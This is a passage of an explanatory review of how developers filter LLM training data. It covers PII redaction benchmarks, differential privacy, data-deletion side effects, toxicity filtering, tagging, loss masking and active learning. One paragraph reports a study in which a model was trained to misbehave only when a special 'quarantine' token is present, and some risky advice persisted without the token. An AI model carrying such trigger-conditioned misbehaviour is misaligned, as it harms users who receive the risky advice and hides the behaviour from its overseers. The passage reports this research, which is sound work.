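A trained redaction model learns from texts in which someone has marked the personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop, assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as a private person's name or a password, or to none. Users can make it more or less cautious but must retrain it to change the categories, according to de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

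A general language model can follow written instructions about what to remove, including details that fit no standard category. Some guardrail models also look for privacy violations.

Processing time largely determines which of these tools developers use on a training corpus. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) timed several designs on short invented résumés. Text patterns took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé and Presidio took 37.59. At those speeds, one processor would need about 56 hours for a billion résumés with patterns and more than 10,000 hours with Presidio. A general language model would take far longer.

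In the same test, patterns caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed the name of every person listed as a reference. Presidio caught all of the details. But the test was easy, since all 100 résumés had the same layout and drew their references from only five names.

### One paragraph, four results

Suppose someone posts this on the town forum:

> The hostel manager is Rose Adeyemi, on 07700 900142 or rose@hostel.example. will on the front desk is no help. The planning reference is 07700900615. And the town's only midwife is on antidepressants.

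The table shows what each kind of detector would probably do, given how it works.

| Detail | Text patterns | Name recognition | Trained redaction model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Removes | Misses | Removes | Removes |
| Email address | Removes | Misses | Removes | Removes |
| "Rose Adeyemi" | Misses | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| "will" | Misses | Probably misses | May remove | Probably removes |
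| Planning reference, which is harmless | Wrongly removes | Keeps | Probably keeps | Probably keeps |
| The midwife's medication | Misses | Misses | Misses | Removes if the instructions cover it |

The name "Will" is hard to detect because it is also a verb and the writer didn't capitalize it. In a similar example from *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

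The last sentence contains no name or number, but everyone in the town knows who the midwife is. A language model told to remove health information could delete the reference to antidepressants. Without the word "only", the sentence would identify her just as well, but a detector would have to know how many midwives the town has to recognize this.

### How often detectors fail

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. It sorted the personal details into three levels of sensitivity, the highest of which includes health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio had a recall of only 0.07 on these most sensitive details, compared with 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio mainly looks for names, places and formatted numbers, which probably explains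 most of its misses. It also found only 2% of partial details, such as a name cut down to an initial, while the two language models found 78% and 84%.

The language models' results may be inflated, because invented records often state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real people do. The sensitivity levels are also uncertain. Two people who checked a sample gave the same level 90.5% of the time, but much of this agreement could be chance, because their kappa was only 0.25.

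Redaction software can also raise many false alarms on real text. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics tutoring sessions from which the tutoring company had removed personal details using Presidio and its own rules. Of 4,648 messages with redactions, 3,015 (64.87%) contained at least one wrong redaction. The software mistook parts of calculations for phone numbers, course numbers and driving licences. It also missed personal details in 201 messages, including names in 159 cases. The company could not share the original text, so a language model inferred from the surrounding messages what each redaction had hidden, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

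The researchers then replaced the redactions with invented text and compared several detectors. Presidio had a precision of 25.4% and a recall of 74.7%. The best language model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 88.8% and a recall of 76.4% when told which passages were mathematical. It raised far fewer false alarms but still missed nearly a quarter of the personal details. The comparison may favour language models, since one of them helped produce the reference labels.

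Police reports are a harder test because one missed name can identify someone. California requires prosecutors to make their first decision about charges from reports that don't reveal names, race or skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, used public records requests to collect 4,879 reports from 42 states, and tested redaction tools on 1,067 of them. Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of these reports and Privacy Filter in 66.6%. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.5, to look for the missed names, and corrected its counts using a smaller sample labelled by people.

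The researchers' own tool, bc2, sends each report to GPT-4.1 with detailed instructions. It missed a name in only 2.1% of reports, but it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones, because the researchers improved the instructions by studying errors in the same set of reports. OpenAI's GABRIEL, which used GPT-5.4 and did not have this advantage, missed a name in 22.8% of reports, which was still much better than Privacy Filter.

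### Why one tool has such different scores

OpenAI's own figures for Privacy Filter look much better than the police results.

| Test of Privacy Filter | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Invented, six languages | Recall 98.0%, precision 94.0% |
| SPY | Invented legal and medical questions | Recall 79.5%, precision 41.4% |
| Details with no surrounding text | Invented | Recall 58.4%, precision 81.6% |
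| REDACT, most sensitive details | Invented, 25 languages | Recall 57% |
| Police reports | Real | At least one name missed in 66.6% of reports |

Much of the difference comes from how each test measures failure. OpenAI's recall is the share of tokens that the tool finds, while the police study counts a whole report as a failure if the tool misses a single name. Suppose a tool finds 98% of names and a report mentions names 50 times. If the errors are independent, the tool will miss at least one name in 64% of such reports (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A tool with 98% recall can therefore fail on about two-thirds of reports.

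Privacy Filter's accuracy also depends on the text. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it may miss unusual names, initials and names with titles, all of which are likely to appear in police reports. It also relies heavily on context. It found 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, but only 31.8% when the number stood alone. Web pages often list numbers with little explanation.

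Finally, the tests define personal information differently. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so when Privacy Filter correctly finds a relative's name, that counts as an error. After OpenAI trained the tool further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its recall and precision both rose to about 96%. A developer with its own labelled examples could probably get a similar improvement, but only on texts like those examples.

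### People whom nobody names

Even a tool that finds every name can leave a person identifiable. Walia and colleagues measured how well a statistical model could predict from a police report whether the person arrested was white. The model scored 0.821 on the original reports, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing the details that California requires prosecutors to hide lowered the score to 0.702. Using bc2, which also removes addresses, landmarks and hairstyles, lowered it to 0.627. The remaining clues came from other parts of the reports.

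Removing everything that reveals a secret can also remove much of a text's harmless information. In *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), language models redacted 514 real emails and essays, following a written policy on what to keep secret. The benchmark lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the original texts. When the models only masked words, they removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9%, by rewriting each text twice, but it kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. That loss might be acceptable for a confidential memo, but it would make a training corpus much less useful.

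### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images whose web addresses come from Common Crawl. Its makers warned that it probably contained sensitive data, and they added software that blurs faces. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in the collection. They estimate that it also includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million faces that the software failed to blur.

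The estimate of 100 million missed faces is consistent with the software's recall, which CommonPool's makers had measured at about 90.5%. If that figure held for the whole collection, the estimate would imply just over a billion faces in total. Résumés are much rarer, at about one in 94,000 images, so a developer who checks a random sample of 10,000 would usually find none and could easily conclude that the collection doesn't contain any.

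Hong and colleagues also examine which duties US state privacy laws and data protection laws elsewhere place on developers who train on such data and on companies that use the resulting models. Some privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. They argue that lawmakers should narrow this exemption so that it no longer permits indiscriminate scraping. For example, a person may have uploaded a résumé to find a job, and someone else may have posted it without asking.

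The audit also criticises leaving removal to the people affected, who would have to discover that they are in the collection and then find every copy. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same kind, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. CommonPool also distributes links instead of images, so each user downloads a new copy, and users can switch off the blurring.

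### Privacy depends on the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why sharing public information can still violate privacy. Each setting has norms, or shared expectations about who may pass on what, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks them. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the terms on which people share it.

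A midwife's doctor may properly tell her pharmacist, "She is on antidepressants." The same sentence violates the midwife's privacy if the pharmacist tells her employer or a neighbour posts it on a forum. Only the sender, the recipient and the terms on which the information is shared have changed.

Training a model creates another flow of information, to everyone who uses the model. This flow can be proper if the hostel manager's number comes from the contact page, but not if it comes from the angry thread. A corpus filter could sometimes tell the two apart if text extraction had recorded what kind of page the text came from.

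A fair criticism is that the theory gives developers questions to ask but no rule they can program. It also doesn't settle what to do when people in the same setting disagree about its norms.

### Rules borrowed from courts

Courts have had to turn norms about personal information into rules, because they publish documents about people who did not choose to be in them. Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues at Stanford collected court opinions and other legal texts in a dataset called Pile of Law, partly to find rules that a filter could copy. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes their findings.

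No US court system reveals dates of birth, social security numbers, financial account numbers or children's names. Other privacy rules depend on the case. Courts usually name the people in a civil lawsuit and publish criminal records, but they often use pseudonyms for victims of sexual assault. Judges can also protect the names of people who seek asylum or disability benefits.

The team trained a model to predict whether a paragraph from an immigration case should use a pseudonym, and it was right 80% of the time. References to torture and asylum made it more likely to choose a pseudonym than references to crimes did, which matches the courts' practice. A filter can therefore learn some contextual rules from examples. But a filter that is wrong one time in five could expose many asylum seekers, and US courts' rules may not suit other countries or a web forum. Even a strict rule can be hard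 to apply outside a court, since a web page that names a child may not give the child's age.

### Differential privacy

The methods described so far depend on recognising personal information. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains. A common method caps the effect of each training example and adds random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

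Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in one record, such as one web page. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0, one record can multiply a probability by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose a model trained without the midwife's secret would produce it by chance once in a million attempts. Adding one page with the secret could raise this to at most 1.65 in a million.

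This protection weakens quickly if many pages contain the same secret. With 20 pages, the limit applies 20 times, so the probability can grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The formula would then allow the model to reveal the secret in up to 2.2% of attempts, though the actual rate may be lower.

A developer could restore the protection by treating all the pages about one person as a single record, but would first have to find those pages, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models still leaked personal information despite differential privacy and redaction, and leaked more of it when it was duplicated.

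### Removing some people's data

Some laws let people ask an organisation to delete their data. For a language model, the most reliable way to do this is to remove the data from the corpus and retrain the model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that doing so can expose other people's personal information.

In one experiment, researchers inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on the result. They sent the model 25,000 prompts and noted which addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the text, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model hadn't. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after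 four rounds of deletion.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been unusually predictable to the first model, so they were probably already close to being extractable.

Adding data to a training set can also put people already in it at risk. The researchers trained ten models on growing sets of addresses. They could extract up to about 7.5 times as many of the addresses in the original tenth when they trained on the full set as when they trained on that tenth alone. Similar names seem to be part of the reason. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When the researchers removed the later text that overlapped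 with the names in those addresses, only 10 could still be extracted.

These experiments studied email addresses in small, fine-tuned models, so the effect could be weaker or stronger when a large model is pretrained. Still, they suggest that developers should not judge a deletion only by whether the deleted person's details are gone. They also suggest that removing a whole type of detail before training is better than waiting for individual requests, although any addresses the detector misses will remain in the corpus.

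## What removal does to the trained model

Removing personal information or abusive text from a training set may change a model in ways its developers did not intend. For example, deleting some people's email addresses can expose other people's. Most experiments on abusive text measure toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes insults, threats and swearing. Developers usually want a model that rarely writes toxic text but reliably recognises it, since a chatbot has to respond sensibly to abusive messages and a moderation tool has to detect them.

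### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* describes an early test of whether filtering achieves both aims. The researchers took a version of C4 without its word-list filter, scored every page with Perspective API and removed pages that scored above a threshold. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered corpus, fine-tuned it on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text. The table compares each model with one trained on all the pages.

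| Filter | Text kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Inverse filter, which removes the least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Filtering worsened recognition, though only slightly with the milder filters. The loss was larger on the hardest test, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 at the strictest threshold. Having 39% less text to learn from may explain some of the loss, but it cannot explain all of it, because the inverse filter also removed text and recognition improved.

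Removing the 27% of C4 that a quality classifier rated worst increased the model's toxic output by 11.1%. Books in the Pile scored well for quality but were also unusually profane, so filtering for quality can improve the writing in a corpus without making it more polite.

Reducing toxicity can also make a model worse at minority dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On harmless tweets, one method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers' ratings of how well the models continued tweets also fell further for African American English than for White-aligned English.

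Xu and colleagues altered a finished model instead of filtering its corpus, so their figures do not measure how much damage a corpus filter does. However, they trace the problem to biased toxicity labels, and corpus filters often depend on such labels too. One of their four methods, further training on comments labelled non-toxic, also resembles training on a filtered corpus. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Johannes Welbl and colleagues as further evidence that detoxifying training data marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

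### The case for keeping some toxic text

Developers normally train a model further after pretraining to follow instructions and avoid abuse, and few people use it before then. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore judge a corpus by how the model behaves after these corrections, and that including some toxic text makes the corrections work better.

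Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it for concept i as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will also make it worse at informal speech. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

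They then tested the idea on language models with one billion parameters. They trained the models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Afterwards they tried several corrections, including steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering finds directions in the model's internal numbers that separate toxic from harmless text, and shifts the numbers along those directions while the model writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

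The table shows results for models trained on C4 alone and on the mixture with 10% 4chan text. Perspective rated the toxicity of the models' answers to two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training text and correction | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4, no correction | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
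| With 4chan, no correction | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| C4, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. After weak steering or DPO, it was clearly less toxic, at almost the same loss. Strong steering made it the least toxic of all but raised its loss sharply, so its general ability probably suffered. The 4chan text helped little when the correction was ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, after which the two models scored 37.6 and 39.3 on ToxiGen. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again above that share.

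A separate experiment makes it less likely that the benefit came from training on forum conversations in general instead of from the abuse in them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, trained a model further on Reddit threads that contained toxic comments. The model got better at recognising toxicity when they included the toxic sentences, but not when they used only the harmless ones.

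ToxiGen's toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, so these results are more relevant to hate speech than most toxicity scores. But they do not show that web text should be left unfiltered. A corpus that is one-tenth 4chan contains far more abuse than most web text. The models were also small, and toxicity was scored only with Perspective, whose errors on dialects and quotations could affect the results. Finally, the benefit depends on the correction, so anyone who obtains the uncorrected model has a more toxic one than filtering would have produced.

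### Large models and low-quality text

Mohri and colleagues question whether large models need quality filters. They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest models performed best when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually performed better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

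Even adding web pages with their words in random order improved the larger models, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about France and Paris still links the two words. One possible explanation is that only a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good text.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat training on text selected by one standard set of filters only once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

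The finding does not carry over directly to hate speech. None of the five filters targets abuse, and the main measure was how well the models predicted general and educational text. A model can do well on that measure and still write more abuse. In the 4chan experiment, adding 10% toxic text raised the loss by less than 1% but raised the toxicity of uncorrected output by 20% on one test and 48% on the other. If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers of very large models will have less reason to remove badly written text, but they may still want to remove harmful text.

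### Filtering single tokens

Some filters aim to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, because their models were too small to learn those subjects well enough to test.

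The filter worked on individual tokens because a page about gardening may contain one sentence about treating an infection. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the gardening advice. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. It marks the medical tokens, and the developer can then replace them with a placeholder or leave them in the text without training the model to predict them.

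When trained with hidden tokens, the largest models (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Rathi and Radford call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not noticeably affect scores in other subjects.

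The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse health questions while answering others. After this training, the model with hidden medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. This seems to contradict the finding that models need toxic text to recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that their task was easier because the model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

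Hate speech is different because it mostly uses ordinary words. A model can learn every word of "Go back where you came from" from harmless pages, so the sentence stays familiar even after hateful pages are deleted. The model has to learn when the sentence is an attack, which is closer to telling two branches of medicine apart. We can therefore infer little about hate speech from the 7,000-fold figure.

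The method also needs accurate labels. The medical classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, and adding even a few random errors to its decisions made the filter much less effective. Hate speech classifiers make far more mistakes on ordinary posts. Lowering the threshold can compensate by removing more text, but in a hate speech filter, much of that extra text would probably be harmless writing in minority dialects or about minority groups.

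### Tagging

A developer can label harmful text instead of deleting it. A classifier scores each text, and software adds the score or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the text. During pretraining, the model learns what kind of writing goes with each label. When someone uses the model, software begins the prompt with the label for harmless text, which makes a harmless continuation more likely.

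Li and colleagues tested two versions of this method, numerical scores and written labels. Both reduced toxicity much more on ToxiGen prompts than on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with numerical scores and to 19.0 with written labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was 31.2 for C4 without labels, 28.3 with numerical scores and 30.1 with written labels.

Developers can also use labels to screen a model's output. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) inserted a warning token at random points in harmful training text, so the model learned to predict the token in harmful passages. While the model writes, a program called SafeBeam follows ten possible continuations and drops those in which the warning token is most likely to come next.

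Bad behaviour that training ties to a label can still appear without the label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave only when a special "quarantine" token is present. They then trained it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in its instructions. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had not learned what the token meant. Instructions similar to those used in training brought some of the bad behaviour back. The method also did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

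Those experiments did not involve hate speech. If a classifier that tags hate speech wrongly marks African American English as toxic, asking the model for non-toxic text will steer it away from that dialect. Xu and colleagues found this kind of damage when they used biased labels to steer GPT-2. Tagging at least leaves the dialect in the corpus, so the model can still learn to understand it.

### Leaving flagged tokens out of the loss

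A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, which is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Masking removes the flagged tokens from this sum. A classifier gives each token a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the loss becomes

L = −Σ (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

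When lᵢ is 1, the term is zero, so the model isn't trained to predict that token. The token stays in the text, however, and the model can use it to predict the harmless words that follow. The model can therefore learn what a slur means from other people's reactions to it, without being directly trained to write it.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which adds −Σ lᵢ log(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) to the loss. This term penalises the model for giving a flagged token a high probability.

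The study continued training a one-billion-parameter model on about four billion tokens, 5% of them from toxic Reddit threads. Both versions recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same threads and produced much less of it. The stricter version, which penalises flagged words, became worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. The penalty probably makes the model avoid similar language in general, so wrongly flagging harmless text does more damage than under plain masking.

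Rathi and Radford tested masking on medicine and found it less secure than hiding the tokens. Restoring the lost knowledge by further training took roughly four times as much text after hiding as after masking. Masking lets a model learn about text that it is not trained to write, which helps it recognise slurs but also makes it harder to keep dangerous knowledge out.

### Rewriting, and when to start

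Rewriting replaces a harmful text with a safer one. Sam and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful pages, keeping the useful facts and adding an explanation of why the behaviour is dangerous. The model turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The new texts were then added to the corpus. Pleias used a simpler version of this method for its historical texts.

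Sam and colleagues tested when rewritten pages and refusals should appear in pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One group had these texts from the start, and others had only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. A final group had only safe text throughout, as if a filter had deleted everything harmful.

The models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, introducing the new material after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models. After further training on mathematics, which can weaken a model's safety training, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning token meant. Average scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%,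 so the new material did little to harm the models' abilities.

These results are evidence against relying on deletion alone, but they do not isolate the effect of rewriting. The safe-only models also had no examples of refusals in pretraining, and models given the new material earlier also saw more of it. The tests covered harmful requests in general, and a model that learns to refuse them may still fail to recognise a coded insult.

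Rewriting also changes what the corpus records. A rewritten racist pamphlet no longer shows how its author argued, and the language model doing the rewriting may add mistakes or misread a dialect.

### One court report, four treatments

Suppose a local newspaper publishes this:

> Daniel Hale, 41, called the bus driver a [slur] and told him to go back where he came from, the court heard. The magistrate said this was racial abuse and fined him £400.

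The newspaper prints the slur in full. A filter that reacts to the word might handle the page in any of these ways.

| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing from the page | Nothing | Loses an accurate report and the magistrate's judgment |
| Tagging | The whole page, labelled "toxic" | The slur and the fact that it is abuse | May associate court reporting with toxicity |
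| Masking | The whole page, but with no reward for predicting the slur | That the magistrate called the words racial abuse | Still teaches the model to write "go back where he came from" |
| Rewriting | "Hale racially abused a bus driver and was fined" | What happened in court | Loses the link between the slur and its meaning |

Masking suits this page best, because the harmful word is short and the text after it explains why it is harmful. Deleting the page is the worst choice, since it would help a model recognise abuse. A tag such as "quotes abuse" would be better than "toxic", but the classifier would have to distinguish quoting from attacking, which many existing classifiers do badly.

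If a forum post consists entirely of slurs, masking every token reduces the loss to zero, so the model learns nothing and the computation is wasted. Tagging the post would preserve it as an example of abuse. If the corpus already contains thousands of similar posts, deleting it loses little.

### Which harms call for deletion

Labelling or masking hate speech is usually better than deleting it completely, because a model needs examples to recognise it. Developers can still delete repetitive abuse, because the milder Perspective filters reduced toxic output with little loss of recognition. Pages that quote, report or answer abuse are more valuable and are often the ones that filters remove by mistake. The evidence comes mostly from models with one or two billion parameters, so the best proportion of toxic text for today's leading models is unknown.

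A developer who releases a model's parameters has a stronger reason to delete abuse from the training text, because other people can run the model without SafeBeam or steering, or reverse its later training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely more on these corrections.

Well-known falsehoods are also better labelled than deleted, as in the immunization experiment, but a developer who cannot label them should remove them.

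Private facts differ from hate speech and misinformation because having them in a model is itself harmful. Tagging a fact as "private" in the training text would still leave it in the model, where someone could try to extract it. A model can learn to recognise breaches of privacy from invented examples instead of real people's prescriptions.

Masking names in training text does not fully protect the people it describes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented authors but masked the authors' names. The model then wrote a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal training. But when a question included an author's name, it gave a fully correct answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% before it had learned the facts. The researchers wanted this result because they were looking for a way for models to learn from copyrighted books. With medical records,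 it would be a leak, because anyone who knew a patient's name could ask the model about her health.

Developers should therefore delete both the private fact and the name attached to it. If the rest of the page is useful, they can cut or rewrite only the sentence containing the fact. They should delete dangerous technical knowledge for the same reason, and the medical experiment suggests that removing it token by token can work. But that experiment removed a whole subject, whereas a private fact may appear in a single sentence that no classifier recognises as private.

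## Active learning: choosing which texts people should judge

Deleting, tagging and masking all depend on a classifier to find the harmful text, and most classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. People can label thousands of texts, but a web corpus contains billions. If developers pick those thousands at random, annotators spend nearly all their time on harmless text.

When OpenAI built its moderation classifier, hateful threats made up only 0.017% of the user prompts it sampled (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). Annotators would have to read about 5,900 random prompts to find one. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers 8.3 cents per text. At that price, finding one hateful threat would cost about $490.

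Active learning tries to reduce wasted labelling effort. A classifier trained on a few labelled texts scores the unlabelled ones, and software uses the scores to choose which texts people should label next.

### The loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set, perhaps 20 texts, that includes both harmful and harmless examples, and have people label it.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled texts.
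3. Score every text in the pool, a large collection of unlabelled texts.
4. Apply a selection rule to pick a batch, such as the 50 texts with scores closest to 0.5.
5. Ask people to label the batch, and add it to the labelled texts.
6. Retrain the classifier and return to step 3, or stop.

Retraining after every label would make the best use of each one, but it takes too much computation with large models, so developers usually select texts in batches. They can also select from a sample of the corpus instead of all of it. In its experiment, OpenAI scored 500,000 texts per round and had people label about 2,000 of them.

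There is no standard rule for when to stop labelling. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Labelling stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of the projects, and after a test on separate labelled texts in 30%.

In an idealised case, active learning needs far fewer labels than random sampling. Suppose all texts lay on a line from harmless to harmful, and the classifier only had to find the point where one becomes the other. Labelling the text in the middle of the uncertain stretch would halve that stretch each time, so the error after n labels would be about 2⁻ⁿ. With randomly chosen texts, it would be about 1/n, according to the MIT course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets*. Reaching an error of 1% would take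 7 well-chosen labels or about 100 random ones. The difference is smaller in practice because real texts differ in thousands of ways and annotators contradict each other.

### Selection rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the texts about which the classifier is least sure. A common measure is entropy. If p is the classifier's score for hate speech, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

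A score of 0.5 gives 1 bit of entropy, the maximum. A score of 0.1 or 0.9 gives 0.47 bits, and a score of 0.01 or 0.99 gives 0.08. The rule therefore sends people the texts with scores near 0.5.

Another measure is the margin, the gap between the two most probable categories:

margin(x) = p(most probable category) − p(second most probable category)

The rule picks the texts with the smallest margin. With only two categories, margin and entropy rank texts in the same order. With three, they can disagree:

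| | Hateful | Offensive but not hateful | Harmless | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| Text B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

A margin rule picks text A, which would help the classifier separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. An entropy rule picks text B, for which all three categories are still plausible.

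A committee rule trains several classifiers on the same labels and picks the texts on which they disagree. If K classifiers each vote 1 for hateful or 0 for not hateful, and μ is the average vote, the disagreement is the variance:

V(x) = (1/K) Σ (yₖ − μ)²

Five classifiers that split three to two have a variance of 0.24, and a unanimous committee has a variance of 0.

All these rules can fill a batch with near-copies. If the classifier is unsure about one joke, it will be unsure about all fifty versions of it, and labelling the fiftieth teaches it almost nothing. Diversity rules spread the batch out. One version represents each text as a list of numbers and picks the text that is furthest from anything already labelled:

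x* = argmax over x of [ min over labelled texts s of d(x, s) ]

Here d is the distance between two texts. Another version groups the pool into clusters of similar texts and selects the few most uncertain texts from each.

Finally, when a harm is very rare, it can be better to pick the texts that the classifier rates most likely to be harmful, x* = argmax p(hateful | x). An early classifier is often wrong about its top-scoring texts, so annotators also see plenty of borderline cases, not just texts it already classifies correctly.

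Uncertainty sampling was by far the most common choice in the projects that Romberg and colleagues surveyed. It is simple, but it does not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

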